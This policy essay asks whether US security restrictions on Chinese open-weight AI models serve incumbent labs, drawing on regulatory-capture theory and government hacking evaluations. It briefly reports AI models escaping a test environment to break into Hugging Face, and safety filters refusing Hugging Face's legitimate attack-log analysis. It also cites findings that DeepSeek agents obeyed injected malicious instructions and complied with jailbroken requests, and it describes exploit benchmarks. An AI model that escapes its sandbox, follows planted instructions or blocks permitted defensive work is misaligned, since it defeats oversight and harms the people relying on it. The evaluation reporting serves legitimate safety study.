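# When national security arguments about AI risk serve incumbent commercial interests

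## AI models, the firms that sell them and the government's security powers

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a cheap AI model nearly as good as the best American ones, and promised to let anyone download it. Officials in Washington were soon discussing restrictions on Chinese models, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Critics, including the White House's outside AI adviser David Sacks, said restrictions would benefit the leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic.

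A security restriction on AI can both make a country safer and enrich incumbents, the established firms whose market position a rule could protect. Here, incumbents include chipmakers and cloud companies as well as AI labs. So we can't tell much about whether a restriction is justified just from the fact that somebody profits. It matters more what the rule would stop, who made the decision, and whether anyone outside the government could check the evidence.

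### Open and closed models

The kind of AI model in dispute is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture has the whole working system.

With a closed model, the developer keeps that file on its own servers or a partner's. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a dispute over two Anthropic models, explains that the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights or the code. The developer can refuse a request, repair a fault, cut off a customer or switch the model off.

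The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so other people can run and change it on their own computers. Nobody can recall those copies afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases much of his case against powerful open models on this point, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 showing that users can quickly remove such safeguards.

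The same property makes a ban hard to enforce. Regulators can hardly see which model a company runs on its own hardware. Companies also retrain and compress these models and mix in their own data. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that it is then hard to say which part is still foreign. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks what a ban would mean for a Chinese model that an American startup had improved.

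Local control has its uses, though, including for security. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack code. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. According to Hugging Face, as quoted by Uren, the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

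### Who earns money from which kind

A closed lab sells access to a model nobody else has, and it can maintain its prices only while there is no cheap substitute of similar quality. A good open-weight model is such a substitute. If open models win, Axios expects AI to become more like a commodity, which would reduce margins for OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to sell shares to the public.

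Chipmakers have the opposite interest. Nvidia sells processors to whoever runs a model, so every additional model creates more demand. In July 2026 it signed an industry letter in favour of open-weight AI with Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others, then launched an alliance that calls for regulatory support for open models. Cloud hosts, which rent out computers, can also charge for running models that others developed. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, so American hosts presumably already earn something from Chinese AI.

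Airbnb is one of the firms that build on open models and mostly want them to be cheap. Its customer-service agent uses Qwen, made by China's Alibaba. Anysphere built a version of Kimi into its coding tool Cursor, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes these cases and says that Reuters' parent company also uses Qwen.

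Publishing a model's weights can help a little-known foreign firm win users abroad who might not trust its servers. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, told an interviewer in 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". The American companies Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI also publish open weights.

Who gains from a restriction depends on whether it targets models by origin or by capability. An origin-based rule, which bars Chinese models because they are Chinese, would remove the cheapest competitors of the closed labs and of Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, which publish open weights. Companies like Airbnb and Anysphere would bear the cost. A capability-based rule would apply to models according to what they can do, whoever made them. If it also required safeguards that the developer can keep in force after release, open-weight models could hardly comply.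 Meta's most capable models would then be shut out along with Moonshot's, leaving only the closed labs at the top of the market.

Even the closed labs can't be sure they would gain, because higher AI prices could slow adoption and hurt their margins, as Axios notes. Firms also don't always take the side that their revenue would predict. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed the letter supporting open weights, while Anthropic did not. But signing a letter is easy, and companies may ask for something different in private.

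### Warnings, purchasing bans and disclosure

When Congress wrote most of the powers that officials could use here, it was thinking of other things, such as network equipment, weapons components and the assets of hostile governments. Some of these powers are much stronger than others.

A warning is the mildest of the government's security powers. An agency can issue one on whatever evidence it has, and because a warning does not require anyone to act, a company harmed by it has little to appeal against. Axios reported that in 2025 the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing an advisory on Chinese AI labs, but officials wary of regulation stopped it.

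Published test results can have a similar effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It has orders to evaluate American and foreign models and to track the adoption of foreign ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

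NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in 2025, describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government and as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. On the same page, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declares that "American AI dominates" and calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may be sound, but CAISI is in an awkward position because the department that publishes them also wants American AI to win.

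Purchasing bans go further, because they take away a customer. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which brings together defence, homeland security, intelligence and procurement officials, can order agencies and their contractors to remove a product. It issued its first public order in September 2025. The Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", called the 1260H list after the section of law behind it, and added Alibaba in June 2026. Listed firms can sue to be removed. Lowe explains in *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, a fact sheet and critique of the various lists, that the Pentagon may no longer contract with listed firms, and from June 2027 may not buy goods or services that contain their components. These rules legally bind only the government's own purchases, but Lowe expects that a company with even one Pentagon contract may want no connection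 with a listed supplier.

A disclosure requirement would instead work through reputation. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a requirement that American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters' three sources couldn't say whether the idea would become a formal rule, so there is no standard of evidence or route of appeal to describe yet. At that point, officials had taken no punitive action against any Chinese AI company.

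### Commerce's supply-chain rules

The security power that most closely fits a foreign AI model is a set of Commerce Department rules on "information and communications technology and services" (ICTS). The rules carry out a 2019 executive order that lets the Commerce Secretary stop Americans from buying, importing or using technology from companies subject to a "foreign adversary" if the Secretary finds an undue or unacceptable risk. The department's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021) named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro as foreign adversaries, and the Secretary can change that list without asking for public comment.

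The current version of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024) covers artificial intelligence by name and counts electronic transmission as importation. An American company's download of model weights from a Chinese lab would seem to fall well within it.

The Secretary can open a review at will, and other departments get 21 days to comment. If the Secretary then proposes a ban, the company has 30 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages unless it gets permission for more. It has no right to see the government's evidence, classified or not. The Secretary must seek the other departments' agreement before making a final decision, which normally comes within 180 days, and must explain that decision in an unclassified document. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison.

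The worry about commercial influence applies to the factors the Secretary may consider, which include market share and harm to the economy. The evidence can include information that private industry volunteers, so a competitor could supply material that the accused firm never sees. As safeguards, the Secretary may consider whether a milder measure would deal with the risk and whether independent auditors could verify it, but is not required to. The Secretary can also depart from the procedure altogether on finding that following it would probably cause extraordinary harm. In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft rules of this kind aimed at Chinese open models. Axios reported that opponents of regulation inside the administration also blocked those.

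### The Entity List and export licences

Much of the public argument has been about a different instrument, the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, uses it to name foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence. For most listed firms, BIS presumes it will refuse one. The law article *Out of Control* explains that since 2020 the rules for some listed firms have also covered products made abroad with certain American technology, whether or not the product itself is dangerous.

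A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which firms go on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025), a firm that has broken no American rule can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe that it acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, objects that the meaning of "national security" here keeps expanding without clear justification. A listed firm can ask the same committee to remove it, but it stays on the list while it waits. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the general federal law on public comment and judicial review (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024), which leaves firms only narrower ways to challenge them in court.

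Committee approval doesn't guarantee a listing, either. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that, as of June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI lab DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If the government can delay acting on a security finding for diplomatic reasons, it is presumably also using the finding as a bargaining chip.

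BIS can also require a licence for a type of product or a type of use. In November 2026 it began to require one for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to the BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS may not have been the agency that decided on it.

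The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose export controls fastest through an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received one covering access to two of its models by any foreign person anywhere. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because BIS had for years advised companies that remote use of software was not an export.

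All of these controls govern what leaves the United States or what reaches a foreign party. They fit AI badly, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that with a hosted model, only access crosses the border and the weights stay put. The problem is simpler with Chinese open-weight models, because Americans download them from abroad. Axios' source said an Entity Listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to a lab's models, but BIS states that a listing doesn't prohibit purchases from the firm, though it treats any dealing with one as a red flag. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC has been on the list since 2022, and Lowe reports that Apple is nonetheless looking to buy from it. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for Moonshot to get American chips. It wouldn't make it illegal for an American company to download Kimi,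 although the company's lawyers might well advise against it.

### Emergency powers and acts of Congress

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the President much broader authority. The President can declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, largely on their own assessment of the evidence, and then block dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury administers most of the resulting sanctions. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table" over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

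An amendment to IEEPA bars the government from controlling "informational materials", and according to Harvard Law Review, an AI model and its outputs arguably count as such. This limit could matter a good deal for open weights. The supply-chain rules rest on the same statute, so a court that accepted the argument might have to apply it to them too.

Congress can bypass the agencies. In 2024 it passed a law that named the video app TikTok and its Chinese owner ByteDance, and barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app unless ByteDance sold its American business. Such a law needs no finding by any department, and a court can overturn it only on constitutional grounds. The law also lets the government add other apps controlled by a foreign adversary, but Lowe notes that it covers only public-facing apps with many users, not software for businesses. It might therefore cover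 DeepSeek's chatbot app, but probably not the weights that DeepSeek publishes for other companies to run.

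## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

A law that names one company, as the TikTok law named ByteDance, plainly helps that company's rivals. It is much harder to find out whether the rivals brought the law about and whether it left the public worse off. Scholars have argued about such cases since at least the 1950s. They usually suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry's actions steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

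### Why firms want regulation

The most influential account comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. The state has the power to coerce, which firms lack. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

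Stigler thought that most industries would rather have the government limit entry than give them subsidies. A subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. A tariff limits entry only by foreign firms, so new domestic firms can still enter and compete the gains away, unless the industry needs a scarce resource, such as oil-bearing land.

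The most advanced AI models may be a similar case. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that training such a model is expensive, serving each extra user costs very little, and computing power, data and talent are all scarce. If few new American firms can enter the market, the existing ones gain more from a ban on foreign models.

Consumers rarely stop regulatory capture, because each loses too little to make studying the rule worthwhile, while each firm stands to gain a lot. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the same in technology law, with companies like Google and Facebook shaping the rules meant to constrain them.

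Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Road wear can't explain the difference, because a heavy load presumably does the same damage to a road in either case.

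### What would count as proof

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. But he set the pattern for many later accusations by inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that practically every rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners nearly always finds some.

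On their definition, regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated definitely enough that somebody could prove it wrong;
2. that policy shifted away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
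3. that the industry intended the shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Capture is easier to find under a looser definition. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* defines it simply as public bodies coming to act for corporations instead of people, and counts 249 cases in 100 articles.

Several famous examples fall short of the stricter standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would in time adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast band, which limited the room for new stations to compete with existing ones. In their *Conclusion* to the same book, Moss and Carpenter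 report that a closer look at the history revealed essentially no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

The Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to a proven case of regulatory capture. According to Stigler, it had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. But Carpenter and Moss think the airlines' role has not been fully proven.

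Moss and Carpenter accept that such a high standard of proof will miss some real capture. Firms seldom write down that they intend to harm the public, and in security matters the government may classify whatever records exist. Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) called evidence on the causes and consequences of capture scarce, and they later thought this was still broadly correct. A lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that capture did not occur.

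Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it completely. In the simplest version, capture is weak as long as the rule's benefits exceed its ordinary costs plus the harm that capture adds, and strong once they fall below that total.

Suppose a ban prevents $100 million of damage and costs $40 million. If lobbyists get it widened in a way that costs the public another $30 million, the public is still $30 million better off with the ban, but should want it narrowed. If the widening costs $80 million, the public would be better off with no ban at all. The damage that a security measure prevents may be enormous, so a rule that prevented a real catastrophe could be worth keeping even if an incumbent had drafted most of it.

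An industry can also capture policy by weakening a rule or preventing one. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and suspect it is now more common than the kind that keeps competitors out. A firm that opposes a safety rule therefore deserves the same scrutiny as one that calls for it.

### Protectionism, lobbying and threat inflation

Protectionism means shielding domestic firms from foreign competition, whatever reason the government gives. It doesn't require capture, since a minister who wants national champions may act without any firm asking, and capture can involve only domestic firms, as it did with the truckers and railroads of Texas.

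Lobbying is a broader category than regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because firms have technical knowledge that officials need. On their account, participation leads to capture only if the resulting policy harms the public. A policy that enriches an industry isn't capture if the industry had no influence on it.

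Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Agencies may do it to get bigger budgets, and politicians may do it to win votes, so it doesn't require a commercial motive. A firm can also capture policy while describing a threat accurately, if it persuades officials to choose the remedy that hurts its competitors most.

Sometimes a firm's interest matches the public's, and a good rule may still favour large firms as a side effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the trials that prove a new medicine safe far more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. These are real drawbacks, but a country might reasonably accept them in exchange for safer medicines and banks.

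### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the name "bootleggers and Baptists" for a common kind of alliance, in which a moral party and a commercial party support the same rule for different reasons. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists made the public argument, so the bootleggers didn't need one, and politicians could cite the moral argument while pleasing both groups.

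According to ProMarket, Peltzman concedes that Stigler's theory has no role for campaigners like Greenpeace. Yandle's idea fills that gap. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, applies the idea to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

But the label doesn't show whether the advocates are right. The Baptists may have been right about the harm alcohol does, regardless of the bootleggers' profits. It is more useful to ask where the two groups would disagree. For example, only the Baptists would want the police to close illegal stills as well. Similarly, someone who worries only about dangerous AI models should want a rule based on what a model can do, while an American lab that mainly wants fewer competitors would prefer one based on where the model comes from. So the details of a rule are usually better evidence than the list of its supporters.

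### When officials depend on firms for information

Firms can also influence officials through what they tell them. Dal Bó's review uses a three-level model in the style of the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, typically with a legislature at the top, a regulator in the middle and a firm at the bottom. The firm knows its own costs but the legislature does not, so the legislature relies on the regulator to find out. If the regulator discovers something inconvenient for the firm, the firm gains from the regulator's silence and may be willing to reward it, perhaps with a job later.

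Firms don't need to reward officials for overlooking problems that the officials never discover. Wei and colleagues describe how firms can choose which problems officials discuss, withhold or selectively release information, or send officials more of it than they can digest. The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules let competitors volunteer evidence, which leaves room for these tactics.

In an interview with ProMarket, the legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler process called cultural capture, in which an industry sways regulators through prestige or information instead of money. These regulators may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and the public suffered.

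*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, partly because the subject is so technical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks that only the developer of an advanced model could take primary responsibility for, such as checking its training data for security vulnerabilities and monitoring its use for illicit requests. A regulator would therefore learn about many problems from the company that caused them.

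Metcalf's case also rests on the high stakes. Officials who fear a catastrophe may accept a costly rule on thin evidence because wrongly rejecting it seems much worse. The third reason is that a few large firms dominate the field, so they can agree on a common position more easily than hundreds of small ones could, and officials have fewer other experts to turn to. Vipra and Korinek also warn that concentration may lead to more capture, though they see a possible benefit, because a firm with less competition may be under less pressure to release a model before it is safe.

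These reasons to expect capture don't prove that any particular AI rule is captured. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who shows that in complicated fields the public may do better with regulators who rely on industry than with a ban or no regulation. Government testers like CAISI and UK AISI make officials less dependent on firms. They should help especially with open-weight models, which a tester can run without the developer's cooperation.

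### How much an interested warning is worth

Suppose an AI company that would profit from a ban on a competitor's model warns officials that the model is dangerous. The warning may be true, but officials learn less from it because the company might have said the same about a harmless model. How much they learn depends on how much more likely the company is to give the warning when the danger is real than when it isn't.

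In this example, which uses invented numbers, officials initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The company would warn them 95% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and the company would warn about 190 of them. It would also warn about 480 of the 800 harmless ones. Of the 670 warnings, 190 would be correct, so a warning raises the officials' estimate from 20% to about 28%.

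An independent tester reports danger for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. In the same thousand models, that means 180 correct reports and 80 false alarms, so a report of danger raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to about 69%. The tester misses more dangerous models than the company does, but its reports of danger are more informative because it raises so few false alarms.

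Even if a company warned about every competitor, dangerous or not, its warnings would leave the estimate at 20% rather than lower it. So the company's motive doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The company's silence would be quite informative, because it stays silent about only 10 of the dangerous models but 320 of the harmless ones, which would put the chance of danger at about 3%.

Officials can also combine the two sources. If the company warns of a danger, the chance rises to about 78% if the tester confirms it and falls to about 4% if the tester finds nothing. This assumes that the tester's mistakes are independent of the company's. A tester who relied on the company's data or its choice of tests would tend to repeat its mistakes, so the second report would add little.

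In a real case, officials would have to guess most of these rates and then decide what to do with the answer. A 28% chance of a serious attack might easily justify a few weeks of testing, or even a temporary restriction, but it would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

The same skepticism applies to companies that deny a danger. A firm that builds its product on a cheap Chinese model has a reason to call the model safe and any restriction on it regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture.

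### Five questions for a security measure

Proof of what an industry intended usually comes years later, if it comes at all. Someone who has to judge a security measure now can get further with five questions:

1. Is there evidence of the threat from someone who does not gain from the measure?
2. Does the measure reach the threat?
3. Does it treat equal risks alike, whatever their origin?
4. Would a narrower measure do?
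5. Who gains, and what part did they play?

Some of these questions matter more than others, so the answers can't simply be added into a score. A measure that doesn't reach the threat has no security benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, which is almost enough reason to reject it. If a narrower measure would work, officials may only need to amend the original. A measure can also fail on evidence, reach, equal treatment and narrower means because officials were careless, without any industry influence, so only the question of who gained and what they did bears directly on capture.

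The American limits on oil imports from 1959 to 1973 are a good test case. Their official purpose was to secure enough domestic oil for a war. Knowledge Problem's *Politicized Implementation of U.S. Oil Import Quotas, 1959-1973* (2013) explains that the government estimated demand for oil, subtracted the expected domestic supply, and let imports fill the gap, with various adjustments. Stigler put the cost to the country at $5 billion or more a year.

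The worry about war was reasonable, but this formula did little to estimate what the armed forces and essential industries would use in wartime. It based the quota on how much American producers could sell, and in effect reserved that much of the market for them.

The measure partly addressed the threat by keeping domestic wells in business, but it also made the country burn more of its own oil in peacetime, which left less in the ground for a war.

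The quotas do badly on equal treatment. A right to import was valuable because foreign oil was cheaper, and the government allocated these rights by refinery size. In 1959 the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, though someone could defend the allocation on the ground that many small refineries are harder for an enemy to destroy than a few big ones.

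The government had cheaper options. It could have stored oil for emergencies, or it could have used a tariff, which would also have held back imports. Stigler pointed out that under a tariff the Treasury would have kept the profits.

Both the refiners and the domestic oil producers gained from the quotas. Stigler thought the producers would have been just as happy with a tariff or a cash payment, but that free quotas suited the refiners in particular, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. He estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion a year in cash as attractive as quotas that cost the country twice as much.

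This makes the quotas look protectionist and a poor way to prepare for war. Capture is also plausible, but Stigler inferred it largely from who gained, plus a joke about Petroleum Club members laughing at the defence argument. Meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence of what the refiners asked for and how officials responded.

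## What tests show about dangerous open models

The dangerous-capability claim is that a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a model's weights are open, outsiders can check this claim better than most security claims. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have tested such models, mostly for hacking. Until the summer of 2026, their results gave little reason to fear Chinese models in particular. That changed with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced that August.

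### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models, tools and knowledge allow. If a criminal can get the same attack code from another model, withholding this one prevents very little harm.

The idea shaped American policy in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency compared open models with closed ones and with older technology such as the internet. It found too little evidence to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and advised the government to keep monitoring open models.

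How much danger an open model appears to add depends on which model it is compared with. A weak one may seem to add nothing next to the best closed model, even if it gives attackers something they can use privately. Closed labs watch for misuse and block it, so Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models. For an attacker who wants privacy, the better comparison is with the best open model already available. Each more capable release raises that baseline permanently, since nobody can recall published weights, and a second model of the same ability adds almost nothing.

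A high test score is also still some way from a threat. For a model to make the public less safe, all of these should hold:

1. The model really has the capability.
2. Attackers can't get equivalent help elsewhere.
3. The model's safeguards don't stop them.
4. Attackers actually use it.
5. Defenders don't gain as much from it as attackers do.

Laboratory tests can answer many questions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The evidence about how attackers and defenders behave is much weaker and comes only from incidents and arguments.

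### How the hacking tests work

Many of the comparisons use ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The scoring software runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points. A crash earns a few points, and the full score requires arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any code they choose.

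UK AISI also has a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and clumsy moves carry no penalty, so it resembles a small, badly protected firm much more than a bank.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had inserted into their work. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious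 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A company could reasonably have refused to let DeepSeek handle its email after reading these results. But a model that is worse at hacking is also less useful to a hacker, so most of the results were evidence that DeepSeek was a poor product. Only its weak safeguards gave any support to the claim that it had dangerous capabilities.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested that November, was only a modest improvement. It solved 40% of the tasks on one hacking test, the same as DeepSeek V3.1. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 49.5%, and its closed model, GPT-5, solved 73.5%. Kimi beat gpt-oss on another hacking test, so neither was clearly the better tool, and an attacker who wanted an open model had little need for a Chinese one.

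The gap then narrowed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in May 2026, solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, solved 39%. CAISI judged it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

UK AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The new range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not the best model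 at hacking in its own time.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

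A score of zero out of 41 doesn't prove that a model can't do such tasks, because a model with a 7% chance on each task would still score zero in about one such test out of twenty. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and an attacker with many badly protected targets can keep trying. UK AISI put the price of one long attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a real network, however, nine failed attempts might well alert someone.

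### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks during training, so it must have expected the model to get better at them, though perhaps not so quickly.

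At first, Z.ai reserved the most sensitive functions for selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That restriction could last only until Z.ai released the weights. Z.ai was by then on the Entity List, but the listing did not stop it from publishing a model.

Greg Brockman, president of the American competitor OpenAI, published a warning about open models with advanced hacking skills three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On September 17 CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. On September 29 Anthropic, another American competitor, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic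 had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders since April because it could build complete exploits on its own.

The main figures come from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

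Officials should discount this warning, as they would any competitor's, but only slightly, because others have checked its central claim. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in October. The model achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 tasks, with one attempt at each. Anthropic's success rate would predict about five, so the two results are consistent.

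日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on that test, also gives CAISI's score of about 9.8 points out of 16 and Z.ai's own score of about 8.7. The table shows ExploitBench scores as a share of the available points. CAISI produced the American scores, working with UK AISI on the one for Kimi K3.

| Model | Developer and type | American score | Japanese score |
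|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, open-weight | 21% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, open-weight | 32% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, closed | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, closed | 41% | not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, closed | 57% | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, open-weight | 61% | 52% |

The table shows a very large jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months, which Z.ai achieved without training a new base model. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, because CAISI took the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3, which raises a score.

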